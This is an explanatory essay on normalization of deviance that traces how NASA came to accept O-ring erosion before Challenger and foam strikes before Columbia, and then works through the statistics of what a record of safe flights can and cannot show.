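NASA accepted more kinds of damage over time, but the depth of the erosion did not grow. By late 1985 the accepted damage ranged from erosion of a primary ring to erosion of its backup. Each kind was only a little worse than something NASA had already accepted, and the original standard had allowed none of them.

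Vaughan considered the first acceptance of an anomaly critical. A manager told her that after that, "You can't go back." Each later decision seemed correct and unremarkable by itself, and the damage came at intervals, so no single incident stood out. The people involved saw the overall pattern only in hindsight.

### Three causes

NASA came to accept more damage because its standard for acceptable damage kept moving. Vaughan named three causes that let this continue for years without anyone stopping it, and argued that none would have been enough alone.

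She called the first the production of culture. The managers and engineers who worked on the boosters gradually came to share a belief that the joint was safe, and they interpreted new evidence through that belief. Some signals were mixed because engineers fixed a problem and several undamaged flights followed. Others were weak because the cause seemed unlikely to recur. One weak signal was the cold before the January 1985 flight. Florida had just had three nights of about 20°F, and nobody expected that again. When erosion became common, the signals became routine, and the group took the repetition as proof that it understood the joint.

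In her 1996 book, Vaughan compared the group's faith in its backup ring to a paradigm, the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's term for the methods and assumptions a scientific community shares. She thought only a signal too clear to misread could have overturned that faith. The comparison helps explain why people kept relying on the backup ring for three years after NASA had officially stopped doing so.

The second cause was the culture of production, the schedule and cost pressures that everyone at NASA took for granted. NASA had sold the shuttle to Congress as a bus service to orbit that would largely pay for itself, and declared it operational after four flights. One booster manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on parachutes than on O-rings, because an expensive booster sank if its parachute failed, while eroded O-rings had no serious economic consequences.

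This pressure also changed the effect of NASA's high technical standards. Since the Apollo Moon program, engineers had needed quantitative evidence rather than hunches to support a launch recommendation. As long as the booster group had figures showing that the joint would hold, it could not interrupt the schedule to test why the rings were eroding. People who felt uneasy therefore lacked the data to make their case. In the ASA Culture Section's *Four Questions for Diane Vaughan* (2018), Vaughan also stressed the professional culture that engineers absorb in training, where they learn to expect compromises between cost, schedule and safety. NASA's compromises therefore did not strike them as improper.

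The third cause was structural secrecy. In *System Effects*, Vaughan defined it as the way an organization's structure and people's dependence on others for information hide the seriousness of a problem from those who oversee safety. This can happen without anyone concealing anything. At the lowest level of the flight readiness review, engineers argued for whole days over thick packages of charts. By the top level, the same analysis filled two pages, took ten minutes, and no longer included the doubts and contradictory data. Senior officials had no analysis of their own to compare it with. NASA's internal safety staff depended on the agency for money and authority, and the independent safety panel visited rarely and heard only about problems that NASA's engineers already considered serious.

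Structural secrecy convincingly explains how officials could know about the erosion and still misjudge it. But it does not remove all individual responsibility, since somebody chose which facts to leave out of the two pages.

All three causes were at work on the night before the launch. Thiokol's engineers hurried to finish their charts so that NASA could decide before fuelling began, because draining the tank again would be expensive. They divided up the work and never checked the charts together. Some of the charts had previously supported recommendations to launch, and others contradicted the 53°F limit. Managers who trusted the joint and expected rigorous figures therefore saw the charts as a weak signal. The participants were also at three sites and could not see one another. During Thiokol's private discussion, its engineers did not know that people at the other two sites thought the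 launch was off, or that Marshall's senior decision maker was listing whom to call to stop it.

### How it differs from similar ideas

People most often confuse normalization of deviance with rule-breaking. Someone who breaks a rule knows, or could easily find out, that the rule forbids the act. In Vaughan's account, people follow the procedures while the standard those procedures apply weakens. For example, Marshall no longer classed erosion as an anomaly, so it could stop reporting erosion without seeming to break the reporting rule.

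Before Vaughan's book, groupthink was the leading social explanation of the Challenger accident, according to Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster*. The psychologist Irving Janis used the term for close-knit groups whose members avoid friction to preserve agreement. His eight symptoms included overconfidence, self-censorship and stereotyping of outsiders. Social scientists saw several of these in the launch decision, since the engineers who objected worked for an outside company and NASA had never lost a crew in flight. The silence at the end of the teleconference does look like self-censorship, but the earlier part of the call was openly hostile, and NASA designed its reviews to be adversarial. A theory about small groups also cannot easily explain why the acceptance of O-ring damage lasted for years while people came and went.

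The booster engineers kept measuring, testing and changing the joint, so they were not complacent in the sense of having stopped paying attention. In NASA's archives, Vaughan found a 1985 photograph of two technicians in surgical scrubs fitting an O-ring with antiseptic tape. Managers and engineers told her that their stomachs tightened during countdowns, and some prayed before every launch. They were careful, but in managing a risk they had already decided to accept.

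Normalization of deviance differs from creeping normality, in which people accept a large change because it arrives in steps too small to notice. Engineers noticed each case of O-ring damage, wrote it up and argued about it, and officials then approved it. They overlooked only the combined effect of their decisions.

### Three test cases

Suppose a hospital requires nurses to scan the barcode on every medicine, but the scanner often fails. One nurse knowingly skips the scan to give a drug on time. This violation is perhaps understandable, but it is not yet normalization of deviance, because the nurse still regards it as an exception. The case changes if the whole ward stops scanning, supervisors say nothing and experienced staff teach the shortcut to new ones. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) cites research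 on health care that describes such teaching. Even then, the ward differs from NASA in that nobody has formally reviewed the shortcut and declared it safe.

Suppose that a spacecraft part misses a requirement, and engineers and managers grant a waiver for one flight after a full review. This is not normalization as long as everyone still treats the requirement as the standard and the waiver as a departure from it. It becomes normalization if reviewers cite the first waiver as a reason for the second instead of returning to the original requirement, and people eventually stop thinking of the part as defective. The paperwork may look the same in both cases.

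In the third case, a factory replaces a part every 500 hours until new tests show that it lasts far longer, and engineers openly raise the limit. They have corrected the standard, so nobody has to tolerate a departure from it. This case is the hardest for people inside an organization to distinguish from normalization of deviance, because Thiokol also had tests. But those tests showed only that a damaged ring could still seal, not why gas was reaching it.

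### Objections

Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were, an objection Vaughan raised against the Rogers Commission. Of the 15 working engineers who took part in the teleconference, the commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch. It also retrieved only the booster charts, so its members could not see how common the language of acceptable risk was.

The same objection applies to Vaughan, who studied the O-rings because they had failed. More than 700 shuttle parts had the same criticality rating as the boosters, and NASA accepted anomalies in many components that never destroyed a vehicle. Her study therefore cannot show how often an accepted anomaly leads to disaster. It can still show that NASA's standard changed, because anyone could have compared the 1985 standard with the 1977 one before the accident.

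A second objection is that the danger never became normal to everyone. Leon Ray began criticizing the joint in 1977, and Roger Boisjoly warned in 1985 that it could kill a crew. Vaughan replied that both men had agreed before the teleconference that the boosters were an acceptable risk. She added that the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had recommended launching earlier flights. She also argued that Boisjoly's talk of catastrophe alarmed nobody because "catastrophe" was a standard NASA category for the effect of a failure.

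That may explain how managers read Boisjoly's memo, but it does not show that he was calm when he wrote it. A person can also sign a recommendation without believing in it. One engineer told investigators that he should have done everything in his power to stop the launch, but that his grade was not high enough. When Vaughan sent her draft to the people she had interviewed, only Boisjoly objected to her interpretation, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets."

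The evidence for normalization is thus much stronger for NASA's official decisions than for every engineer's private beliefs. Normalization can continue without everyone's agreement, as long as those with authority accept the risk and those who disagree cannot produce the kind of evidence the organization demands.

A third complaint is that the term now covers almost any bad habit. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* (2017) gives the example of a driver who checks a phone, has no accident and starts to think the habit is safe. The U.S. Army's *When Cutting Corners Becomes the Norm* applies the term to skipped steps and bent rules on driver training. Patient Safety Learning's *Diane Vaughan's theory of the normalisation of deviance* defines it as people exceeding their own basic safety rules without regarding this as deviant. AHRQ, the US government's agency for health care quality,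 summarizes the idea as a culture that minimized or dismissed unwelcome test results. *Reduction of Normalization of Deviation (NoD) Using a Socio-Technical Systems Approach* (Xu et al., 2024) extends it to any improper decision, behaviour or condition that gradually becomes the norm.

Vaughan is partly responsible for how broadly the term is used. In 2004 she suggested that the concept might also explain failing relationships, social agencies that overlook abuse in foster families, and shifts in political ideology. She called the gradual acceptance of anomalies "part of all change". The press also spread the term after the Columbia accident. In *NASA Revisited* (2006), Vaughan noted that it appeared in news reports whether or not the reporters had quoted her.

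A broad meaning is useful because a driver and a space agency can both mistake a lack of harm for safety, but it groups together problems that need different remedies. A hospital can respond to skipped checks by enforcing the rule or by repairing the scanner that makes the rule hard to follow. Stricter enforcement would have done little at NASA in the years before Challenger, because managers believed they were already following the rules. A useful definition should at least require that people once recognized a practice or condition as a departure, and that they came to accept it because it kept causing no visible harm.

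### Evidence from other industries

Researchers have applied the idea to hospitals, oil rigs, railways and many other workplaces. Sedlar and colleagues reviewed these studies to learn what they had in common. In February 2021 they searched four databases for "normalization of deviance", "risk normalization" and similar phrases, and found 147 separate results. They kept papers on safety in high-risk industries and dropped any that discussed only the shuttle accidents, that they could not obtain in full or that used the concept unclearly. That left 33 papers, 14 of them on health care.

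The first author marked the passages on normalization of deviance and sorted them into 25 codes, which the team merged into seven components. Four concern the organization: production pressure, the design of procedures and workplaces, leadership, and culture. The other three are the lack of negative consequences, the response to early warnings, and what the team calls risk normalization, in which people get used to a danger and stop seeing it as one. The team arranged all seven in a loop. Pressure and poor procedures encourage a shortcut, nothing bad happens, people feel less at risk, and they repeat the shortcut until an accident or outside intervention breaks the pattern.

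Papers on different industries emphasized different parts of this loop. Production pressure came up in 11 of the 14 health care papers. Risk normalization appeared in only 3 of those 14, compared with 8 of the 9 papers on energy and process industries and 5 of the remaining 10. Sedlar and colleagues suggest that health care workers may be less open about growing used to risk because medicine tends to blame individuals. They also point out that delay can harm a patient, so a nurse or doctor may take a shortcut for the patient's sake.

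These counts reflect what researchers chose to write about, not how common each factor is in workplaces. Most of the papers were conceptual or drew on accident reports and case studies. The team counted 21 papers that used secondary data and 13 others, 7 of them case studies, although this adds up to 34, one more than the number of papers. One person did all the coding, and the team did not grade the papers for quality. Studies that start from an accident also have a hindsight problem, because they leave out workplaces where people took the same shortcuts and nothing went wrong.

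Sedlar and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call their model preliminary and untested. They recommend experiments in which workers judge invented scenarios, so that researchers can vary one factor at a time. They also recommend studying whether people who deviate without harm become more likely to deviate again. The 33 papers show that specialists in many fields recognize the pattern Vaughan described, but they provide much less evidence about how often it occurs or which of its supposed causes matter most.

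## Columbia: whether the same thing happened twice

The space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on February 1, 2003, killing its crew of seven. Foam from the external tank had struck the left wing during launch 16 days earlier, and hot gas entered the damaged wing during reentry. NASA had known for more than 20 years that debris hit the orbiter during launches, in violation of its own requirements. The accident therefore tests Vaughan's idea on a different part of the shuttle. It explains well how NASA came to accept foam strikes, but less well what managers did after the strike on Columbia.

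### How foam became a maintenance problem

The foam kept the tank's liquid oxygen and hydrogen from boiling and stopped ice from forming on the outside. Ice could break off and hit the orbiter, but so could the foam. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the original requirements allowed no debris from the critical zone of the tank, apart from material that normal heating wore away. Designers therefore built the orbiter's heat shield to withstand only impacts below 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a penny dropped one foot.

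On the first flight, in 1981, debris damaged the heat shield, and NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said they would have found it hard to clear Columbia for launch if they had known this would happen. The flights continued, and orbiters returned with an average of 143 dents in their tiles. During the Challenger inquiry, Arnold Aldrich cited NASA's response to foam damage as an example of how well the shuttle program managed risk.

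Workers could repair tiles between flights, so NASA came to treat foam damage as a "turnaround" issue, meaning a maintenance job before the next launch. Officials also called foam loss both "not a safety-of-flight issue," meaning it posed no threat to the crew or vehicle, and an "accepted risk," meaning a threat that NASA understood and considered unlikely to recur. These two labels contradicted each other, and foam loss did not fit the second label well because it happened on most flights.

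NASA kept trying to reduce the foam shedding. In 1997 Columbia returned from one mission with 308 hits, 109 of them larger than an inch. Engineers linked the increase to a new chemical for making the foam, adopted to reduce the use of ozone-damaging CFCs. Over the next nine flights they thinned the foam in the affected area and added holes to let trapped gas escape. Managers then closed the problem because shedding had fallen to an "acceptable level". The Board pointed out that this was merely the usual level from earlier flights. NASA was now comparing shedding with that level, where the baseline had once been no debris.

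### Seven losses from one place

Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a hand-carved block of foam near the strut that joined the tank to the front of the orbiter. The Board confirmed seven losses there among the 72 flights with pictures clear enough to check, or about one in ten.

| Flight | Missing foam, in inches | NASA's classification |
|---|---|---|
| STS-7, June 1983 | 19 × 12 | Anomaly, closed after workers repaired the orbiter |
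| STS-32R, January 1990 | Part of a gap up to 28 across | Anomaly, closed after engineers blamed trapped gas and added vent holes |
| STS-50, June 1992 | 26 × 10 | Two anomalies, closed by one office as an "accepted flight risk" and by another as "not considered a flight or safety issue" |
| STS-52, October 1992 | 8 × 4 | None, because nobody noticed until 2003 |
| STS-62, March 1994 | 3 × 1 | None, because nobody noticed until 2003 |
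| STS-112, October 2002 | 12 × 5 × 4 | "Action" |
| STS-107, January 2003 | About 20 × 10 × 6 (estimate) | Anomaly |

When NASA formally classified a problem as an anomaly, it had to solve the problem before the next launch or prove that it was not dangerous. After the 1983 foam loss, officials met this requirement by repairing the tiles, and the review documents did not mention preventing further foam loss. As with O-ring erosion, the damage did not steadily worsen, but the official response weakened.

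Two other flights gave NASA reason to doubt that debris was only a maintenance problem. In December 1988, insulation from the nose of a booster hit Atlantis, leaving 707 dents and knocking off a tile. The missing tile happened to cover a thick aluminum plate. The commander, Hoot Gibson, told the Board that without the plate, heat might have burned through. NASA responded by improving the booster insulation.

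Atlantis returned from a flight launched in March 1992 with two gouges in one of the reinforced carbon panels that protected the front edges of its wings. NASA closed the case, calling the damage unexplained but probably caused by debris in orbit. Laboratory tests later found bits of metal in the panel, so foam may not have caused the gouges. But managers now knew that debris could damage a wing panel.

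### STS-112 and the decision to keep flying

On October 7, 2002, a piece of the bipod ramp hit the ring that attached one of Atlantis's boosters to the tank, leaving a gouge 4 inches wide and 3 inches deep. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an anomaly, as NASA had done for every earlier bipod loss it knew about. A board chaired by Ron Dittemore, the shuttle program manager, declined and instead assigned the tank project an "action" to find the cause and propose a remedy.

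The tank project had until December 5 to explain why the foam had come off, although the next flight, STS-113, was scheduled for November 10. Managers later postponed the deadline until after the following mission, STS-107, which was Columbia's last, so NASA would launch twice before getting an explanation.

Jerry Smelser, who managed the tank project, presented the case for flying at the STS-113 readiness review. He argued that:

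- foam had caused no dangerous damage in 112 flights
- the ramp's design had not changed
- experienced workers had applied the foam
- the chance of another loss was no higher or lower than before

The Board found that the design had in fact changed and that the workers' experience did not make another loss of foam less likely. An unchanged probability meant only that the next flight was as likely to lose foam as earlier flights had been.

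NASA's headquarters safety office put the chance of avoiding another foam loss from the same area at 99 percent. To get this figure, it left out three known losses and included the right ramp, which had never been seen to lose foam.

At the review, Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, questioned Smelser's claim that foam was not a safety issue and asked for a hazard assessment. The participants corrected the label to "accepted risk" and approved the flight, but NASA did not change the tank or update its existing hazard report before Columbia flew.

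Managers also had a deadline, because NASA had promised to launch an important section of the International Space Station on February 19, 2004. Headquarters sent them a screensaver that counted down to the date. Delaying STS-113 beyond early December would have kept the station's crew in orbit past their 180-day limit. The Board concluded that the schedule may have influenced the decision about STS-112, but it could not show that managers knowingly accepted more risk to stay on schedule.

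NASA's rules required a discussion of unresolved anomalies before each launch, but not of unresolved actions. The STS-112 foam loss had been treated as an action, so the records of Columbia's readiness review contain no discussion of it.

### The strike on Columbia

Columbia lifted off on January 16, 2003, and the foam hit its wing 81.9 seconds later. Photo analysts noticed the strike the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the impact, and one was out of focus because of a badly maintained lens. Engineers from NASA and its contractors formed a Debris Assessment Team, which estimated the foam's speed at about 510 miles an hour. That estimate later proved very accurate.

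To estimate the damage to the tiles, they used a formula called Crater:

depth = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ_f^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) ÷ (S^(1/4) × ρ_t^(1/6))

L, d and ρ_f are the foam's length, diameter and density. V is the part of the foam's speed directed straight at the tile, and V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. S and ρ_t are the tile's strength and density. The constant 0.0195 came from experiments, so engineers could trust the formula only for impacts similar to those they had tested. They had tested pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, and the piece that hit Columbia was about 400 times as large.

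Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The team discounted this because the formula had overestimated the damage in tests with small pieces and left out the tile's stronger bottom layer. But nobody had tested whether it would also overestimate the damage from a piece this large. The Boeing engineer who ran the calculation had used Crater only twice before and had doubts about using it here.

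The analysis of the wing panels was weaker still. A similar formula, based on tests with ice, predicted that an impact at more than 15 degrees would go through a panel. In one of the team's scenarios, the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the engineers judged that it would not go through at that angle. They did no further calculations for the panels and concentrated on the tiles.

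### Three requests for pictures

The engineers knew that their estimates were uncertain and wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. On January 17, Bob Page, who led the photo analysts, asked Wayne Hale, a launch manager, for pictures. Four days later, a contractor's manager made a similar request to Lambert Austin, who oversaw how the parts of the shuttle worked together. The same day, Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who helped lead the debris team, emailed his superiors to ask whether they could "petition (beg)" for outside help.

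Hale and Austin contacted the Defense Department outside the official channel. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, learned of this on January 22 and asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures, and they said no. She did not ask the debris team, and later said she had not known its members wanted pictures. NASA withdrew Hale's request within 90 minutes of his making it.

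Some of the debris team's members took this as a refusal of their own request. A contractor's manager had told the team's other leader that NASA would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need", and the engineers did not know how to prove one. They could not show that the damage was dangerous without the pictures they were requesting. As on the night before Challenger's launch, the burden of proof had moved to the people who were worried. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it, because he did not want to bypass his superiors.

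Managers also doubted that pictures would help. Nobody in charge of the mission had the security clearance to know how good military pictures could be. Ham said on January 21 that there was not much they could do about damage during the flight. The same day, she wrote to Dittemore that the argument for flying after STS-112 "was lousy then and still is". Her main concern was whether that argument would justify the next launch, which she was also helping to manage.

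At a meeting on January 24, Ham's team heard that the debris analysis was uncertain but showed no risk of heat burning through the wing. Ham confirmed that the damage was only a matter of repairs between flights, and the official minutes omitted the discussion. The engineers had not predicted a disaster either. Two days later, Rocha accepted the last part of the analysis and wrote that there was no safety-of-flight issue, although he and his colleagues still wanted pictures.

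A few days after the accident, Dittemore held up a large piece of foam at a press conference and discounted it as a probable cause. Vaughan recalled him saying, "We were comfortable with it." In July 2003, investigators fired a block of foam at a wing panel from another orbiter at about the speed of the strike on Columbia, and the foam made a hole about 16 inches across.

The pictures might have helped save the crew. At the Board's request, NASA studied what it could have done if it had found the hole early in the mission. It considered rushing Atlantis into orbit to collect the crew or having the astronauts make a temporary repair, and the Board thought such a plan might have worked.

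### The comparison with Challenger

Sally Ride, who served on both inquiries, said she heard "echoes" of Challenger in the Columbia investigation. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had normalized foam strikes just as it had normalized O-ring erosion. In both cases, the first decision to tolerate unexpected damage set a precedent for later ones. The Board compared NASA's range of accepted experience to an elastic waistband because it expanded to include larger deviations.

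The safety staff also failed to challenge either decision. Nobody invited them to the Challenger teleconference. They attended the meetings about Columbia, but the Board found that they "simply listened and concurred".

According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), a NASA history, Vaughan wrote most of the chapter that makes the comparison, so it is not independent support for her theory. But the changing classifications appear in NASA's own documents, so the case does not rest on her interpretation alone.

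Vaughan told Lucchesi, in *Looking Back at the Challenger Disaster*, that Columbia happened because NASA had never fixed the problems behind Challenger. The Board gave a slightly different account, in which NASA made many of the changes that the Rogers Commission recommended, but later managers undid them by cutting staff and relying more on contractors. This was one reason the Board proposed an independent technical authority.

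The Board went too far when it said the two histories had "identical trajectories". It acknowledged some of the differences itself. NASA had expected to replace damaged tiles from the start and had budgeted for it, but it had never planned for hot gas to reach the O-rings. Booster engineers had also written increasingly worried memos before Challenger, and the Board found no similar memos about foam. NASA had normalized foam more completely than O-ring erosion, in the sense that there was no dispute about foam on the eve of Columbia's launch because hardly anyone still saw it as a reason not to launch.

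Columbia fits less well with Vaughan's argument that the people responsible for Challenger had followed NASA's rules closely. In 2002, managers departed from their usual practice when they declined to classify the foam loss on STS-112 as an anomaly. During Columbia's flight, Ham's team met five times in 16 days, although the rules required daily meetings. NASA had also never tested what a piece of the bipod ramp would do to a wing panel, whereas Thiokol had at least tested how much erosion an O-ring could survive.

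The wing panel is the hardest part of the accident for the theory to explain. NASA had years of experience with damaged tiles, but knew of no case of foam breaking a panel. Managers assumed the panels were tough enough. They had normalized foam strikes, but not holes in the wing. Challenger is a partial parallel, because the worst O-ring damage before that accident was in a nozzle joint, but a field joint failed. In both cases, managers became too confident about one kind of damage because earlier flights had survived another.

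### Explanation or description

Some critics have questioned the emphasis on culture. NASA's magazine *ASK* published the objection that "culture" covers so many beliefs and habits that it was unclear what the agency should change (NASA, 2013). Earlier inquiries had usually blamed a failure to follow rigorous engineering methods. *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident* (Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld, 2004) also emphasizes engineering, arguing that NASA built a strong safety program after the Apollo fire, but that most of the program's important functions later disappeared or passed to contractors.

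This engineering explanation accounts better for the mistake about the wing panels. In a thorough hazard analysis, engineers would have examined what foam could do to each part of the orbiter, but NASA had no process that required them to update an analysis after an anomaly. Reviewers whose statement appeared on SpaceRef made a related criticism of NASA's response to the accident, saying that the agency should have understood the physics of foam loss before committing to a new launch date. Normalization is compatible with this explanation and helps explain why such work had not seemed urgent before the accident.

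If the acceptance of foam strikes as normal helps explain the Columbia accident, it should have changed what people did, and the evidence that it did is fairly strong. During Columbia's flight, managers returned to the argument they had approved for STS-113 and compared the new strike with the foam loss on STS-112. In 1988, by contrast, Mission Control had asked the crew of Atlantis to inspect the damage with a camera on the robotic arm the day after launch. The comparison is imperfect because Columbia carried no arm on its last flight, but managers also turned down outside images of the shuttle.

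In the summer of 2002, NASA grounded the shuttle fleet because of cracks in metal liners near the main engines. The agency was already struggling to meet its space station deadline, so schedule pressure alone cannot explain why it kept flying with the foam problem. The Board argued that NASA stopped for problems clearly linked to losing a shuttle, but had already classified foam as routine.

The two shuttle accidents are not enough to predict which anomalies an organization will come to accept, or which of those will cause an accident. Both cases come from the same agency, and investigators studied them because they ended in disaster. Vaughan later studied air traffic control, which *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (Vaughan, 2023) presents as a "negative case" because the system mostly works. More cases of that kind would show whether organizations that avoid disaster also avoid normalizing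 their anomalies, or whether some normalize them too and have been luckier than NASA.

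## What a run of successes shows

Before both shuttle accidents, managers justified the next launch by pointing to earlier ones. Shuttles had returned safely with burned O-rings or missing foam, so managers reasoned that another could too, perhaps with slightly worse damage. By January 1986, 24 safe flights were good evidence that the shuttle was not extremely dangerous. But they gave little indication of whether the risk of disaster was 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, and none of them had tested the seals near freezing.

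### The argument, premise by premise

The managers' argument needs four premises:

1. Earlier flights had the same anomaly.
2. Nothing happened on those flights.
3. There were enough of them to show that the risk is low.
4. The next flight will be like them, or so similar that the difference does not matter.

The more narrowly people define an anomaly, the fewer earlier flights they can learn from. Hot gas had reached the seals on 14 of the 24 flights, and only those 14 could show whether the seals would survive it. Similarly, Jerry Smelser cited 112 flights without dangerous foam damage, but NASA then knew of only four on which the bipod ramp had lost foam.

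No crew had died, but gas had burned seals it should never have touched. Feynman regarded the burns as a warning that the damage might be worse next time.

The other two premises are partly a matter of arithmetic.

### What 24 successes can show

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating risk from a perfect record. After n successes and no failures, the chance that the next attempt fails is 1 ÷ (n + 2). After 24 successful shuttle flights, the rule gives the 25th a 1 in 26 chance of failure, or 3.8 percent. The rule assumes that every flight has the same unknown chance of failure, that one flight's result does not affect another's, and that every possible failure rate was equally plausible at the start. The last assumption is too pessimistic for a spacecraft, because it makes the first flight as likely to fail as to succeed.

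After a run of successes, statisticians can calculate how high the risk could be without making the record surprising. If each flight had an 11.7 percent chance of disaster, 24 flights in a row would succeed only 5 percent of the time, since 0.883 to the 24th power is about 0.05. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 11.7 percent. For the 14 flights on which hot gas reached the seals, the bound is 19 percent, and for the four known losses of ramp foam it is 53 percent.

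These bounds are far above the risks people at NASA were discussing. Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one. Estimates for the main engines varied just as widely. An independent consultant thought they would fail on 1 or 2 missions in 100, Marshall's engineers said 1 in 300, the manufacturer's engineers said 1 in 10,000, and NASA's managers again said 1 in 100,000.

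The table shows how often 24 flights would all succeed at different levels of risk.

| Chance of disaster on each flight | Chance of 24 safe flights in a row |
|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |

The record is therefore strong evidence against a risk of 1 in 4, but it fits the engineers' estimate almost as well as the managers'. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should have given the managers' estimate only a 56 percent chance of being right after 24 safe flights. NASA would have needed about 300 flights without a loss to rule out a risk of 1 in 100 at the same 95 percent standard, which would have taken 33 years at the 1985 rate of nine a year. Ruling out any risk above 1 in 100,000 would have taken about 300,000 flights.

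The true risk may have been higher than either group thought. According to collectSPACE, NASA's shuttle safety office later reviewed three decades of flights and estimated a 1 in 9 chance of catastrophe on each of the first nine missions and a 1 in 10 chance on each of the next 16, including Challenger's last. If those figures are right, NASA had only about a 7 percent chance of completing the first 24 flights safely. The estimates were made in hindsight, and that low probability is some reason to suspect they are too high. But both rates are just below the 11.7 percent bound, so the flights alone could not have ruled them out.

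Feynman pointed to a much longer record than the shuttle's own. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs. He said special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The shuttle had two such rockets, which doubled the risk.

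An analyst could combine this history with the shuttle's by treating the rate of 1 in 50 as 50 earlier firings with one failure, then adding the shuttle's 48 successful booster firings. The result is one failure in 98 firings, or about 1 in 49 for a flight with two boosters. The answer depends on how much weight the analyst gives the older rockets, but no reasonable weighting brings it near 1 in 100,000.

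NASA officials objected that Ullian's figures came from unmanned rockets. They wrote that in a crewed program the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0", and Feynman wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. They also preferred engineering judgment to historical failure rates. That could have been reasonable, but they cited NASA's history of success to support it, and the engineers' own judgment was a thousand times more pessimistic than the officials'.

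### Russian roulette and thinner margins

Feynman compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. A player who spins a six-chamber revolver before each shot faces a 1 in 6 risk every time, and has a 58 percent chance of surviving three shots. The comparison concerns the managers' logic rather than their motives, so Vaughan's evidence that they did not think they were gambling does not refute it.

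Feynman's comparison of shuttle flights to Russian roulette is slightly unfair to NASA. A roulette player already knows the odds, so surviving provides no new information about them, whereas each safe shuttle flight made it less likely that the risk was very high. But Feynman also complained that NASA treated each safe flight as a reason to lower its standards a little, which increased the risk of later flights.

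Lowering a standard is risky because each cut in a safety margin adds more risk than the previous cut of the same size. Suppose the load on a part averages 100 units and varies from flight to flight along a bell curve, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 10. A part that breaks at 140 units will fail about once in 32,000 flights, one that breaks at 130 about once in 740, and one that breaks at 120 about once in 44.

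A team that has flown safely 24 times with the strongest part might switch to the one that breaks at 130 units. It would have a 97 percent chance of another 24 safe flights, even though each flight would be more than 40 times as dangerous. If the team took those successes as permission to use the weakest part, the risk per flight would increase by another factor of 17, but the team would still have a 58 percent chance of 24 more safe flights.

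These figures assume a bell curve and a known part strength. NASA knew less about its seals. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported that by mid-1985 a revised calculation put the greatest possible erosion at 0.070 inch, less than half of what one nozzle ring had lost that April. NASA could not tell from earlier flights how much of the margin remained, because nobody could reliably predict the damage.

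### How a good record can hide growing risk

If people relax a safety margin after each run of successes and never restore it, their record can keep improving while the danger grows. Suppose the risk of disaster starts at 0.1 percent per flight and doubles after every five successes. The table compares the true risk with the estimate from Laplace's rule, which assumes the risk never changes.

| Safe flights so far | Chance of getting this far | True risk on the next flight | Laplace's estimate for the next flight |
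|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 0.4% | 8.3% |
| 20 | 93% | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| 30 | 73% | 6.4% | 3.1% |
| 40 | 26% | 25.6% | 2.4% |

At first the estimate is too high. After 30 flights it is half the true risk, and after 40 it is less than a tenth. If the risk had stayed at 0.1 percent, the chance of completing 40 flights would have been 96 percent instead of 26 percent.

The numbers in this example are invented, and the result is sensitive to how quickly the risk grows. If the risk doubled after every ten successes instead of every five, the chance of completing 40 flights without a loss would be 86 percent. The example also assumes that nobody ever tightens the standard or learns from a close call. It does not describe the shuttle's overall risk, which fell slightly before Challenger, according to NASA's later estimates. But it shows why a perfect record is poor evidence that gradually relaxing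 a standard has been safe. Even if the risk doubled after every five successes, a team would have an 87 percent chance of completing 24 flights without a loss, compared with 98 percent if the risk stayed at its original level.

### Damage without disaster

A team that counts only disasters may learn of rising risk too late. Feynman argued that if the chance of failure is not tiny, engineers should see trouble and near failures within a reasonable number of flights. They can then use those incidents to estimate the risk before anyone dies.

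The booster seals provided that kind of evidence because a disaster required several things to go wrong in sequence. Gas had to erode the primary ring and blow past it, then erode the secondary ring and break through. *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, an appendix to the National Research Council's 1988 review of shuttle safety, gives statistics for the early steps. In field joints, gas blew past about 1.5 percent of the uneroded primary rings but past two of the seven eroded ones. Managers had treated erosion as tolerable because the rings still sealed, yet an eroded ring was far more likely to have let gas through.

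This does not prove that erosion caused the leaks, because gas leaking past a ring can also erode it, and seven rings are a small sample. But erosion tended to accompany leaks, which were the next step toward disaster, so it was hardly a sign of safety.

### The temperature record

The strongest warning in the flight record was about cold, but people could see it only if they included the flights on which nothing had gone wrong. In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published an analysis of the data available before the Challenger launch. Cherry's *Challenger*, a University of Waterloo teaching handout, reprints their introduction, which includes a graph of the seven flights with damaged field-joint seals. The points form a rough U. The flight at 53°F had the most damage, but one at 75°F also had several incidents, so in these seven flights alone, cold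 does not appear to matter.

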